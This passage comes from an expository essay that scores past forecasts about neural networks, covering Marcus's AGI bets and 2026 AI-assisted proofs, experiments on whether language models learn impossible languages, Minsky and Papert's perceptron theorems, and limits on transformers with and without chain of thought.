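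Alexander did bet a reader called Vitor that image generators would learn to combine objects as instructed within three years. After three months he announced that he had won, then conceded that he had been hasty. He properly won in 2025. He also gave a 97% chance that by 2030 Marcus would admit that some deep-learning language model was significantly better than those of 2022. In April 2026, Marcus called Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code the biggest advance since the language model itself. That comes close to such an admission, although Claude Code is more than a language model alone. Alexander gave only roughly even odds to the underlying theory that enough scale turns pattern-matching into reasoning.

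Pinker replied to Alexander in a letter that same year. He admitted that large networks had refuted his intuitions about what such networks could do. But he separated that engineering question from whether people think and speak as GPT-3 does, and he still held that they don't. He argued that GPT-3 needed half a trillion words, that its half-trained output was nothing like baby talk, and that it had no intentions to express. These objections concern whether GPT-3 explains human thought and speech, so better performance does not answer them.

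Pinker's predictions about engineering held up less well. He doubted that larger models would stop making the mistakes Marcus had listed, and remarked that nobody was using GPT-3 to answer email or write a legal brief, except to show off the program. The remark was reasonable in 2022 but out of date within about a year. Pinker also dismissed "general intelligence" as meaningless, so he had made no forecast about AGI that could turn out wrong.

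### Tasks for 2029 and 2027

In 2022, Marcus challenged Elon Musk, who expected AGI by 2029, to bet on five tasks. Musk would win if AI could do at least three of them by then. Wadhwa and Marcus (2022), in *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you're wrong*, raised the stake fivefold, but Musk did not answer.

Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, did accept a bet. In December 2024, he and Marcus set out ten tasks in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* If AI can do eight of them by the end of 2027, Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity that Brundage chooses. Otherwise, Brundage gives $20,000 to one that Marcus chooses. At those odds, Brundage needs more than a 91% chance of winning for the bet to be worthwhile. Forecasters answering the online Metaculus question *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave him a 17% chance around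 January 2025.

The terms are more generous to AI than the list suggests. A task counts if AI could do it with modest resources, such as a million dollars of computing and ten weeks of one person's work, even if nobody has tried. A panel of judges makes the final decision.

Marcus and Brundage also relaxed the task about proofs, after a discussion between Davis and the mathematician Daniel Litt. AI must now translate 20 papers from different areas of mathematics into a form that a computer can check, and it must get all 20 right. The papers may rely only on results that are already in formal libraries or easy to add. Litt had himself bet against AI writing a paper worthy of a prestigious journal. According to Be Giant's *Why this prof bet against AI's math skills*, he had conceded the bet by August 2026.

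### The proofs of 2026

Litt conceded before the biggest results arrived. In September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow that carried a million-dollar prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute. In October, it released hundreds more results. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) cites *Quanta Magazine*'s count of 377, most of which came from a single prompt.

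On 20 November, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns where a certain function equals zero, which is closely tied to how the prime numbers are distributed. Many mathematicians regarded it as the most important open problem in their field. Forecasters as well as sceptics had underestimated AI. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's remark that a week before the release, forecasters still expected a proof in 2035.

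The proof is 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of an argument. The Lean and Mathlib communities confirmed it within a day, according to their report *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). They made sure that the code proves exactly the right statement, then ran it through several independently written proof checkers. Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, did his own check. He reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that all 175,187 files passed and that the proof uses no axioms beyond Lean's three standard ones.

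In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, De Toffoli and Duede object that a proof should give people understanding, and that this one has not. This is a serious objection about the purpose of mathematics, but it has little bearing on Marcus's forecasts, which were about what AI would be able to do.

### How the tasks stand

The judges will rule only after the deadline, so these verdicts are provisional.

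| Task | Deadline | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Follow a new film and know when to laugh | Both | Open. Any invented detail is a failure |
| Answer questions about a new novel | Both | Open, but likely. Metaculus forecasters gave it 99% before 2030 |
| Cook in an unfamiliar kitchen | 2029 | Not done |
| Write 10,000 lines of bug-free code for a non-expert | Both | Partly done |
| Turn published proofs into checkable form | Both | Done in substance |
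| Write obituaries without inventing anything | 2027 | Open |
| Learn almost any new video game within hours | 2027 | Open |
| Write legal briefs without inventing cases | 2027 | Open |
| Write Pulitzer-calibre books | 2027 | Not shown |
| Write Oscar-calibre screenplays | 2027 | Not shown |
| Make a Nobel-calibre discovery with little human help | 2027 | Arguable |

There is a strong case that AI can do the proof task. One number theorist told *Quanta* that Alpöge's argument draws on most of the number theory of the past 50 years. The code depends directly only on Mathlib, Lean's standard library of mathematics, so any published result that the argument needed and Mathlib lacked also had to be formalized in Lean. A system that can do that should be able to handle 20 papers chosen to be manageable, although nobody will know for sure until the judges set the test.

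The same 17 million lines are relevant to the coding task. They far exceed 10,000 lines and meet their specification exactly, but the task requires a non-expert user, and Alpöge is an expert.

For the discovery task, the Riemann proof is important enough but took months of expert guidance. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes solution may be the better candidate, though De Toffoli and Duede report a heated dispute over how much people contributed to it. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, from the newsletter that published Williams (2026), put the solution's cost in the millions of dollars, which is more than the bet was meant to allow. The judges would also have to decide whether mathematics counts as science.

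So Brundage has one task that looks safe and a good case for two more. He needs eight, and two of the remaining tasks depend on literary taste, so Marcus could easily win that bet. Marcus is more likely to lose the 2029 challenge, which requires only three tasks out of five. Metaculus forecasters put the chance that AI will succeed at 96%.

### "Approximately zero"

Marcus scored the ten tasks himself on 2 September 2026, writing in *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage* that "the number AI has solved still looks to be approximately zero" (Marcus, 2026). Even then this was a strict reading, since the bet is about what is feasible and he was counting what AI had solved. The Navier–Stokes announcement came six days later and the Riemann proof eleven weeks later, so by late November his count was wrong about the proofs.

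Marcus reacted to the new results more carefully than the score would suggest. When OpenAI released its batch in October, he wrote in *Complementary remarks from Gary Marcus and Terence Tao* (2026) that the system might be a real step toward AGI or only a clever use of Lean, and that OpenAI had disclosed too little for anyone to tell. He was right that OpenAI had not explained its method or given its failure rate.

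In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude*, published in November, Marcus (2026) called the proof "truly, genuinely amazing" but gave three reasons not to read too much into it. Alpöge had guided the work throughout. Lean is a symbolic system, built on rules and variables, and it came with two million lines of mathematics that people had formalised by hand. Most fields have nothing like Lean to check the answers. He compared the proof to Deep Blue's 1997 chess victory over Garry Kasparov, which did not generalise to much else.

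The third reason is the best, because Marcus predicted in 2024 that checkable methods would help mathematics more than other fields, and so far they have. The first reason is weaker as a point about AI in general, because most of OpenAI's 377 results came from a single prompt.

The second reason has some merit, because a network working with a symbolic checker is the kind of hybrid Marcus had long recommended. But a proof checker mainly rejects bad steps, and here a neural network and a mathematician came up with the good ones. The network also wrote millions of lines in a language full of variables, with no error that any checker could find. If every success with a symbolic tool counts in favor of symbols, the forecast that networks will need symbols becomes very hard to refute. Pinker and Prince's forecast became hard to refute in much the same way when they allowed that a successful network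 might be implementing rules.

In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, Scott Aaronson (2026), the computer scientist on whose blog Pinker's 2022 letter appeared, criticizes a "neverending shell game" in which people deny that they ever doubted AI's latest feat and demand another. This criticism only partly applies to Marcus. Unlike most critics and enthusiasts, he wrote down his tasks years in advance, with deadlines, stakes and judges, so that other people can score him.

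### What held up

In *Superhuman AGI is not nigh*, Marcus writes of his predictions about neural networks since 2001 that "Nearly all of them have held true". That is too generous, given his essay about deep learning hitting a wall and what has happened since, but some of the predictions have held up well.

Marcus's best forecast is about fabrication. In *$10 million says we won't see human-superior AGI*, he says he first warned about it in 2001. A network stores what it learns about similar people in the same weights, so it may transfer a fact about one of them to the others. In his example, a network learns that an aunt has won the lottery and then outputs that similar women have won it too. Language models still make things up in late 2026, and several of the open tasks in the table remain open for that reason. In the same post, from April 2024, Marcus offered to bet against Musk's forecast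 that AI would be smarter than any single human by the end of 2025. Musk did not take that bet either, and Marcus would have won it.

Marcus also argues that AI companies do not earn enough to justify the money invested in them, and he noted that Anthropic's share price barely moved after the Riemann proof. He may be right, but this is a separate question from what networks can do. A company can lose money on a very capable model or make a fortune from a mediocre one, so a crash would not show that networks cannot reason, and the investments could still be unwise despite the proof.

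## Chomsky's two charges: impossible languages and too much data

Most of Pinker and Prince's 1988 charges were about things the past tense network could not do, but one was that it could too easily learn a rule found in no known language. It could learn to form past tenses by saying each verb backwards, so that "brag" became "garb". Reversing a word was about as easy for the network as copying it, because it represented words in three-sound pieces. It could copy a word by linking each piece to itself, or reverse it by linking each piece to its mirror image.

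An engineer would not mind this, because a machine that can learn both English and backwards English is more capable than one that can learn only English. But a theory of the human mind should explain why human languages are the way they are, and a learner that learns both kinds equally easily does not explain why people speak only one. This argument depends on the assumption that languages lack reversal because children could not learn it. There could be another reason, for example that people cannot reverse words fast enough while talking.

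### "Anything goes"

The linguist Noam Chomsky holds that children are born with a universal grammar, a set of principles that limits which languages they can learn. Linguists call a language impossible if it breaks those principles. An example would be a language that forms questions by reversing word order.

In May 2022, Chomsky made the same charge against GPT-3 in a letter that Marcus printed in *Noam Chomsky and GPT-3*. He compared GPT-3 to a theory of physics that consists of the words "Anything goes", which allows every law of nature but also everything impossible. He wrote that GPT-3 "works as well or better" with data from impossible languages.

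In their New York Times essay *The False Promise of ChatGPT*, Chomsky, Roberts and Watumull (2023) stated the claim in absolute terms. They wrote that programs like ChatGPT learn possible and impossible languages "with equal facility", and that they do so "by design". They also objected that ChatGPT needs hundreds of terabytes of data, while a child develops a grammar from "minuscule data".

For the first charge, they linked to one experiment, a 2020 study in which Jeff Mitchell and Jeffrey Bowers showed that recurrent networks could learn to match verbs with their subjects even in partly reversed sentences. Those networks were of an older type than ChatGPT, so the study only weakly supported a claim about all systems like ChatGPT.

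### What the essay predicted

The essay also named several specific failures, which are easier to check.

| Claim about ChatGPT and similar programs, 2023 | Late 2026 |
|---|---|
| They may take "John is too stubborn to talk to" to mean that John will not talk to anyone | ChatGPT already got this right in 2023 |
| They cannot explain the rules of English syntax | False |
| They can predict that an apple will fall but cannot explain why | Models give the explanation when asked, though a critic can say they learned it from text |
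| They can learn both that the earth is flat and that it is round | True, but so can people |
| Their predictions will always be "superficial and dubious" | False, given the mathematical proofs of 2026 |
| They cannot balance creativity with moral constraint, so ChatGPT took no stand on whether to make Mars habitable | Partly about restrictions that ChatGPT's programmers had added and could change |
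| Real understanding cannot arrive while such programs dominate AI | Nobody can score this without an agreed test of understanding |

Chomsky and colleagues predicted only that programs "may well" misread the sentence about John. They could have checked, but Aaronson pointed out in *The False Promise of Chomskyism* that they had not. He reported that ChatGPT seemed to handle the sentence correctly. In an online discussion of the essay, *Contemporary AIs "differ profoundly from how humans reason"* (2023), one reader posted ChatGPT's answer that John is unwilling to listen to others or change his opinions. This is more evidence than Chomsky and colleagues offered, but it is still weak because it is a single answer posted under a pseudonym.

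The claim about syntax lasted a little longer. A later version of *Large Linguistic Models* (Beguš, Dabkowski and Rhodes, 2023) tested how well four language models could analyse newly written sentences. One was "Eliza wanted her cast out", which can mean that Eliza wanted a plaster cast removed or wanted somebody expelled. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 all identified the sentence as ambiguous, but none drew its two structures correctly. OpenAI's o1, a 2024 model that reasons in steps before answering, got both essentially right. It made mistakes elsewhere, but its analysis of this sentence shows that a program can explain at least some rules of English syntax.

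Sceptics then proposed harder tests. In *Fundamental Principles of Linguistic Structure Are Not Represented by ChatGPT*, Murphy, Leivada and colleagues, including Marcus, found that OpenAI's o3-mini-high had trouble with sentences like "More people have been to Paris than I have", which sounds fine but makes no sense. They also told it to pretend that "glart" is both a kind of alien and a verb meaning "please", then asked about strings such as "Glarts glarts glart glart glarts", which can mean that aliens who are pleased by other aliens also please aliens. Futrell and Mahowald (2026), in *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!*, report that although they are professional linguists, they were not sure how to answer either. Claude Opus 4.6 gave the intended answer and added that it depends on whether "glart" takes its subject and object the way "please" does. That is one trial of one prompt,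 but it shows how quickly a list of failures can become outdated.

### Teaching GPT-2 scrambled English

In *Mission: Impossible Language Models*, Kallini, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2024) reported the first large experiment on impossible languages. They started with BabyLM, a collection of English text meant to resemble what a child hears and reads, and made each language by applying its own rule to every sentence. Here is how some of the rules would change "He cleans his very messy desk".

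| Rule | Result |
|---|---|
| Put the words in a new random order each time | No pattern to learn |
| Use one arbitrary order for all sentences of the same length | For example, "messy He desk his cleans very" |
| Reorder each group of three words in the same way | "his He cleans desk very messy" |
| Put every other word first, then the rest | "He his messy cleans very desk" |
| Reverse the sentence | "desk messy very his cleans He" |
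| Mark a singular verb with S, four words after the verb | "He clean his very messy desk S" |

Each rule had a control language close to ordinary English. For the last one, the control put the S straight after the verb. Kallini and colleagues trained the smallest version of GPT-2 from scratch on each language, five times each, and measured its perplexity on new sentences:

$$\text{perplexity}=\exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\ln p(w_n\mid w_1,\dots,w_{n-1})\right)$$

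Here $w_n$ is the $n$th word, or piece of a word, and $p$ is the probability the model gave it. A lower perplexity means the model predicts the text better. A model that always gave the correct next word a probability of 1/20 would have a perplexity of 20, as if it were guessing among 20 equally likely words.

GPT-2 learned each control language better than its impossible versions. Random order was the hardest to learn, followed by arbitrary orders and then shuffling within small groups. But the differences from the controls were small for reversed sentences and smaller still for displaced verb markers.

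Kallini and colleagues therefore looked more closely at the markers and found that GPT-2 did learn to predict an S (singular) or a P (plural) four words after the verb, though less confidently than right after the verb. They also swapped internal states between sentences with singular and plural subjects to see where the model tracked number. It used the same kind of mechanism for the natural rule and the counting rules, but it perfected the natural rule sooner.

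These results refute "equal facility" for this network and these languages. But the network also learned a rule that depends on counting words, which linguists consider impossible in a human language, so both sides could claim support from the experiment.

### Is a hard language the same as an impossible one?

Bowers and Mitchell (2025), in *Studies with impossible languages falsify LMs as models of human language*, argue that the experiment measured the wrong thing. Randomly ordered sentences have no word order to learn. A language with a different arbitrary order for every sentence length is really many languages, which any learner would find harder than one. They think the revealing cases are languages with a simple but unnatural rule, such as partial reversal, and GPT-2 learned those almost as easily as English.

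They overstate their case by writing that Kallini and colleagues reported only two languages as harder than English. Futrell and Mahowald, who both worked on the 2024 experiment, point out that all the languages tested were harder. But the main objection is a good one, because the biggest gaps appeared where a learner with no particular bias toward human language would also struggle.

Futrell and Mahowald also have a good reply, that people may not pass the test either. In a 2003 study by Mariacristina Musso and colleagues, people learned an impossible variant of Italian about as quickly and accurately as the real language. Defenders of universal grammar answer that brain scans showed the language areas less engaged by the impossible rules, so people may have solved them as puzzles. That is plausible, but the claim then concerns how people learn such rules, and a network's perplexity is weak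 evidence about that.

There is also no agreed list of impossible languages. In *Large Language Model probabilities cannot reliably distinguish between possible and impossible language* (2025), Leivada, Montero and colleagues object that the 2024 ranking of languages from less to more impossible was therefore arbitrary. The objection also weakens Chomsky's claim, because nobody can show that networks learn all impossible languages equally well without knowing which languages are impossible.

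### Beyond English

Two teams repeated the experiment in other languages and reached different conclusions. In *Anything Goes?*, Yang, Aoyama and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-2 on translations of the same sentences in 12 languages. In 11 of them, the real language was easier for the model than all its scrambled versions throughout training. The exception was Italian, where swapping neighbouring words made no significant difference.

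However, the network did not separate real languages as a group from impossible ones. Russian, Turkish and Arabic were harder for it than English shuffled in groups of three. This objection is weak because languages can differ in difficulty for many reasons, including how the software divides their words into pieces.

Ziv, Lan and Chemla (2025), in *Biasless Language Models Learn Unnaturally*, compared nine languages with six altered versions of each. GPT-2 did better on the real language in only 28 of the 54 comparisons, about the rate expected by chance. They concluded that GPT-2 lacks the human biases that shape languages.

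The results varied with the type of alteration. When the alteration swapped neighbouring words, GPT-2 did better on the real language in eight cases out of nine, which agrees with Yang and colleagues. When it reversed whole sentences or only exchanged the first and third words, GPT-2 did better on the real language in two cases out of nine. Exchanging two words leaves most of each sentence intact, so the real and altered versions differed little, and the count treats a tiny difference the same as a large one. Ziv and colleagues also seem to have trained one network per language version, while Kallini and colleagues trained five.

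They admit that technical choices, such as how they divided text into words, might explain why their results differ. But they argue that a real preference for human languages should not depend on such choices. This is fair, and it means the 2024 result is less general than it first appeared.

The type of network also matters. *Large Language Models and Impossible Language Acquisition* (2026) reports that GPT-2's error was about twice as high on reversed sentences as on normal ones, while an older recurrent network showed little difference. The set of reversed sentences was small, but the result suggests how the 2020 and 2024 studies could both be right.

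### Slower to learn, but not impossible

Kallini and colleagues suspected that GPT-2 is biased towards languages in which words that help to predict each other are close together, as they usually are in human languages. *Informational Antilocality and the Locality Bias in LLMs* (McInnerney, Storks and colleagues, 2026) tested this with artificial languages in which the last few symbols gave no clue to the next one. In the most extreme language, the last eight symbols were useless, so the network had to look further back.

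GPT-2 eventually came within 1% of the best possible score on every language, but it took longer when the useful symbols were further away. A network that learns by filling in gaps, instead of predicting what comes next, had no such delay. So GPT-2's preference for nearby symbols probably comes from having to predict text in order, as human listeners also do. This preference slows learning but doesn't prevent it, whereas a universal grammar of the kind Chomsky describes would set a firmer limit.

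If the preference only slows learning, more powerful models might overcome it. In *Scaling Makes It Possible*, Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained models of several sizes on the 2024 languages. The table shows how much higher, in percent, each model's perplexity was on the impossible language than on its control.

| Impossible language | GPT-2 (0.1 billion weights) | Qwen2.5 (0.5 billion) | Qwen2.5 (14 billion) |
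|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 83.9% | 33.6% | 39.3% |
| One arbitrary order per sentence length | 58.3% | 21.8% | 17.0% |
| Every other word first | 30.3% | 13.3% | 10.1% |
| Part of the sentence reversed | 9.9% | 5.5% | 2.9% |
| Verb marker four words late | 32.9% | 2.2% | 1.2% |

All the gaps except the one for random order shrink, and some nearly vanish. Jia and colleagues say their findings fit Chomsky's view better than the 2024 results did. But the Qwen models had already trained on 18 trillion words and pieces of words before they were given an impossible language, so they were more like adults learning a secret code based on English than children learning a first language. Size may also matter less than the title suggests. Most of the improvement comes between GPT-2 and the smallest Qwen model, which differ in much more than size. The gap for arbitrary orders did not shrink between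 the Qwen models with 0.5 and 7 billion weights.

The "equal facility" claim is wrong, at least in many cases, for small networks trained from scratch, and close to right for large trained models given simple codes. Neither result shows a limit on what networks can do. The remaining charge is that networks learn some languages that no community speaks, so a theory of the mind based on networks would need something else to explain why no community speaks them.

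### A hundred million words or eighteen trillion

The second charge, about data, has clearer numerical support. Griffiths and colleagues estimate that a human learner encounters 10 million to 100 million words, so 18 trillion is at least 180,000 childhoods' worth of language. Pinker had made a similar objection to GPT-3 in 2022.

The gap is enormous even after allowing for two differences between networks and children. The ratio exaggerates how much text a network needs for English grammar, because the network also learns other languages, programming and many facts from the same text. Children also get help that text does not provide, such as tone of voice, gestures and people who answer them.

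A fairer comparison trains the network on about as many words as a child hears. The BabyLM challenge invites researchers to do this, with a limit of 100 million words, or 10 million in a stricter version. It also supplied the text for the 2024 experiment. Yang and colleagues equate 10 million words with what a child hears in the first two to five years. The organisers reported that the winning entries in the first round, in 2023, did better on the challenge's tests than models trained on trillions of words.

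That does not mean they could talk like a child, let alone like ChatGPT. Griffiths and colleagues, who are sympathetic to neural networks, write that language models are less impressive when they learn from so little data. The tests may also be too easy. *Why Linguistics Will Thrive in the 21st Century* (2023) criticises Zorro, a set of tests designed for models trained on child-like data, because its sentences about words such as "himself" are even weaker than those in an earlier test.

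### Questions a child may never have heard

Chomsky's older argument is about what the data contain as well as how much there is. Linguists call it the poverty of the stimulus, and their standard example is the English yes-or-no question. A child hears pairs like "The dog is hungry" and "Is the dog hungry?" Two rules fit these pairs. One moves the first "is" to the front, and the other moves the main clause's "is" to the front.

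A child could turn "The dog that is barking is hungry" into a question by moving the first "is" to the front, which gives "Is the dog that barking is hungry?", or by moving the "is" of the main clause, which gives the correct "Is the dog that is barking hungry?" Chomsky argued that children follow the second rule although they may hear too few sentences of this kind to rule out the first, so they must be born expecting rules based on structure.

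Researchers can use neural networks to test whether a learner without that expectation would choose the wrong rule. In 2018, Thomas McCoy and colleagues trained recurrent networks to turn statements into questions, and the networks moved the first verb. But Futrell and Mahowald describe a 2025 study by Kabir Ahuja and colleagues that trained networks on the same sentences with a different, more realistic goal. Those networks chose the rule based on structure. This result weakens the claim that learners need an innate grammar to get the right rule from those sentences, but it does not show that children learn it in the same way.

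Bowers and Mitchell think the need for so much data is what one would expect from a learner without innate knowledge of language. Griffiths and colleagues agree that this need shows a lack of human-like biases, but think training can supply those biases, as it did when Lake and Baroni's network practised on tiny languages. Bowers and Mitchell answer that networks prepared for real language with similar practice still needed nearly as much data.

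Futrell and Mahowald accept that people may have innate biases, even ones specific to language. They deny only that these biases must be strict rules about grammar, since networks learn so much with looser preferences. Their case would be much stronger if a network learned to converse as well as a five-year-old from no more language than a five-year-old has heard.

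## Proofs of what networks cannot do

The experiments on impossible languages compared how easily particular networks learned, so a bigger or differently trained network could always change the result. A theorem is the strongest kind of claim that networks cannot do something, because if its assumptions hold, no amount of data or training will produce a counterexample. But theorems about networks describe idealised machines and tasks, and their assumptions may not fit the machine people are arguing about.

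### Exclusive-or in four inequalities

Exclusive-or is true when exactly one of two inputs is on. Suppose a single unit has input weights $w_1$ and $w_2$ and turns on when its weighted input exceeds a threshold $\theta$. To compute exclusive-or, the unit must satisfy four conditions at once.

| First input | Second input | Correct output | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off | Off | Off | $0 \le \theta$ |
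| On | Off | On | $w_1 > \theta$ |
| Off | On | On | $w_2 > \theta$ |
| On | On | Off | $w_1 + w_2 \le \theta$ |

Adding the second and third conditions gives $w_1 + w_2 > 2\theta$. By the first condition, $\theta$ is not negative, so $2\theta \geq \theta$ and therefore $w_1 + w_2 > \theta$. That contradicts the fourth condition, so no weights work. Rosenblatt's training procedure finds suitable weights whenever they exist, but here it would keep adjusting the weights forever. The output units of the 1986 past tense network had the same limit.

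Adding one hidden unit removes the limit. The hidden unit receives both inputs with weights of 1 and has a threshold of 1.5, so it comes on only when both inputs are on. The output unit receives each input with a weight of 1 and the hidden unit's signal with a weight of −2, and its threshold is 0.5. With one input on, the output unit's total is 1 and it comes on. With both on, the total is 1 + 1 − 2 = 0 and it stays off.

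### What Minsky and Papert proved

In *Perceptrons* (1969), Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert, who worked on symbolic AI at MIT, proved far more general limits. They studied machines that classify a picture in two stages. First, a set of detectors each examine some part of the picture. Then a single threshold unit adds up their weighted outputs. Training changes only the weights and threshold of that final unit.

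The detectors need some restriction, since otherwise one of them could compute the answer and the final unit could just pass it on. Minsky and Papert wrote, "If we do not make restrictions, we do not get a theory". They mostly limited either how many points each detector could take as input or how far apart those points could be.

A perceptron in the book's sense can compute exclusive-or if one detector looks at both inputs, as the hidden unit above does, although popular accounts such as IISc Connect's *The Perceptron* present exclusive-or as the problem these machines could not solve. The book's theorem is about parity, which is whether an odd number of inputs are on. Exclusive-or is parity for two inputs. A perceptron can compute parity only if at least one of its detectors looks at every point in the picture, however many other detectors it has.

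Liu (2023), in *Reading Perceptrons*, goes through the proof, which has three main steps:

1. Moving the black points around does not change how many there are. So if some set of weights computes parity, averaging those weights over every rearrangement of the picture still gives the right answers.
2. After the averaging, the total vote depends only on the number of black points, $t$. If no detector looks at more than $k$ points, the total is a polynomial in $t$ whose highest power is at most $k$.
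3. The correct answer changes every time $t$ increases by one. With $n$ points, the polynomial must therefore cross the threshold $n$ times, which requires a highest power of at least $n$. So $k$ cannot be smaller than $n$.

Rosenblatt's Mark I had 400 light sensors, and each of its detectors received signals from at most 40 of them. By this theorem, no training could have taught it to tell whether the number of lit sensors was odd or even.

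The theorem is damaging only to the extent that its restriction is reasonable, because parity is easy without it. For 400 inputs, 400 hidden units are enough. Each hidden unit is connected to every input with a weight of 1, and the units' thresholds are 0.5, 1.5, 2.5 and so on. If $t$ inputs are on, the first $t$ hidden units come on. Their connections to the output unit have weights of 1, −1, 1 and so on, so the total is 1 when $t$ is odd and 0 when it is even.

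### Three bars and two links

The book's other famous result is about connectedness, or whether a figure is all in one piece. It applies to perceptrons whose detectors each look at a small area. The figure might be three long horizontal bars, one above another, with a short link at each end joining the middle bar to either the top bar or the bottom one. If both links go to the same bar, the remaining bar is disconnected.

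Suppose that a perceptron answers "connected" when its total vote is above zero, and that moving either link to the bottom bar adds 2 to that total. In the table, the total starts at −1.

| Left link goes to | Right link goes to | In one piece? | Total vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | Top | No | −1 |
| Bottom | Top | Yes | −1 + 2 = 1 |
| Top | Bottom | Yes | −1 + 2 = 1 |
| Bottom | Bottom | No | −1 + 2 + 2 = 3 |

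The bars are so long that no detector can cover both ends. Moving the left link therefore adds the same amount wherever the right link is. Each move must add enough to turn a "no" into a "yes", so making both moves raises the total even higher, and the perceptron gets the last figure wrong. Other numbers would lead to the same error.

A program that works one step at a time does not have this limitation. Liu describes how Minsky and Papert designed a simple robot that crawls over the picture and decides whether it is connected while storing only two locations. They treated perceptrons' inability to do this as a weakness compared with ordinary computers. David Block, a colleague of Rosenblatt, replied in a 1970 review that people cannot see parity or connectedness at a glance either. The book's cover showed two spirals, only one of them connected, and readers had to trace the lines to find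 out which. Block's point holds if the aim is to model human perception, but it does not help anyone who wants a machine to do the task.

### A guess about deeper networks

The theorems did not cover networks with several trained layers. Minsky and Papert offered only an "intuitive judgement that the extension is sterile" for those networks, and they called confirming or rejecting it an important research problem. They saw no reason to expect the perceptron's attractive features, such as its learning theorem, to carry over.

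That was a forecast, and it was wrong. The past tense networks of 1991 and today's language models are extensions of this kind. But Minsky and Papert were right that the guarantee would not carry over. Backpropagation usually finds good weights in practice, but there is no proof that it will find the right weights whenever they exist.

### Did the book end the research?

Researchers knew the limits of single-layer networks, and some had moved to other work, before *Perceptrons* appeared. These dates do not fit well with the common story that the book stopped work on neural networks until the 1980s, or with IISc Connect's statement that the critique "triggered the first AI winter". J. K. Hawkins had used exclusive-or to illustrate the limits of single-layer networks in a 1961 review, which explained that extra layers would help if anyone could train them. In 1962, Rosenblatt listed separating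 a figure from its background among the hardest problems he faced. The Stanford engineer Bernard Widrow tried to train several layers, failed, and turned to antennas and telephone lines around 1965. At about the same time, a group at the Stanford Research Institute gave up its network machine and began building a robot with symbolic methods. Rosenblatt kept working until he died in 1971, but he was having trouble getting larger grants before the book appeared.

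The Open University notes that cuts in US government funding affected almost every kind of AI research, so a book about perceptrons cannot explain all the cuts.

The book still mattered. In 1981 Minsky told an interviewer that researchers had published several thousand papers on perceptrons and that "our book put a stop to those". Stephen Grossberg, who worked on networks throughout the 1970s, also recalled its discouraging effect. Minsky's arguments could have hurt perceptron research even before 1969, because he had been making them at conferences since the late 1950s.

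Olazaran (1996), in *A Sociological Study of the Official History of the Perceptrons Controversy*, gives the most convincing explanation of why people came to read the proofs as showing that neural networks had no future. He attributes this reading to the rise of symbolic AI, which by then had the funding and the authority. The proofs were conclusive about perceptrons with restricted detectors, but they left open much of the question of what researchers should do next. The revival of the 1980s supports his explanation, because researchers restarted the work without having to overturn a theorem. In *One AI or Many?*, an essay on the Daily Papert website, Papert later mocked the standard history, in which he was one of the villains, as a fairy tale about two sister sciences.

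### Transformers that answer at once

Parity returned fifty years later as a test for transformers. The computational linguist Michael Hahn proved limits on them in *Theoretical Limitations of Self-Attention in Neural Sequence Models* (2019). A transformer combines information from different positions by taking weighted averages. Changing one symbol in an input of $n$ symbols always reverses the parity, but it typically shifts such an average by only about $1/n$. As the input gets longer, the network's responses to an odd string and to an even string that differs by one symbol therefore become almost the same, so it cannot classify both correctly with high confidence.

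Hahn rightly regarded the implications as mainly theoretical. In 2022, David Chiang and Peter Cholak designed a transformer by hand that computes parity correctly for inputs of any length. On longer inputs its confidence fell towards 50%, as Hahn had proved it must, but they showed that layer normalisation, a standard component that rescales a network's internal values, could restore it.

William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved a broader limit. They assumed that a transformer has a fixed number of layers, that the precision of its numbers grows only slowly with the input's length, and that it answers immediately after reading the input. Such a transformer can solve only problems in the class TC⁰, which are those that a fixed number of layers of threshold units can solve, where the number of units in each layer may grow with the input. Parity is in TC⁰, as the network with 400 hidden units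 illustrates, so this theorem does not rule out a transformer that computes parity.

Tracking five shuffled cups is a better example. Somebody swaps two cups at a time, and after a long series of swaps the network must give their final order. Most computer scientists believe that no fixed number of layers is enough for series of every length. The limit depends on that belief, written as TC⁰ ≠ NC¹, where NC¹ is a larger class that contains the cup problem. Under similar assumptions, such a transformer also cannot always tell whether a path links two points in a diagram, so connectedness is again a problem.

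### What happens when the model writes out its steps

A person watching the cups would keep track of the order after each swap. A language model can do the same by writing the order down, because what it writes becomes part of its input. Researchers call this written work a chain of thought. Each new word passes through all the network's layers again, so writing a thousand words adds a thousand passes of computation.

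Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out how much this helps.

| Steps before answering | What a transformer can compute |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About 10 for an input of 1,000 symbols (logarithmic) | Slightly more at best, and nothing that needs more than a very small memory |
| About as many as there are symbols (linear) | Anything that a machine with a fixed number of internal states can compute, including the cup problem |
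| A fixed power of the number of symbols (polynomial) | Everything an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time |

The third and fourth rows assume a small change to the standard design. With that change, the limit on models that answer at once no longer applies to a model that can write enough before it answers. Minsky and Papert's robot had also outperformed the perceptron by working in sequence.

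More layers would also help. A network can combine neighbouring swaps into pairs, then pairs into fours, and so on, which takes only ten rounds for 1,024 swaps. Merrill and Sabharwal proved in 2025 that transformers whose number of layers grows this slowly can solve both the cup problem and the path problem. *Compositional Reasoning with Transformers, RNNs, and Chain of Thought* (2025) finds a similar trade-off for questions that require combining many smaller answers. Under standard assumptions, the number of layers in a transformer, the memory of a recurrent network or the number of written steps has to grow with the size of the question.

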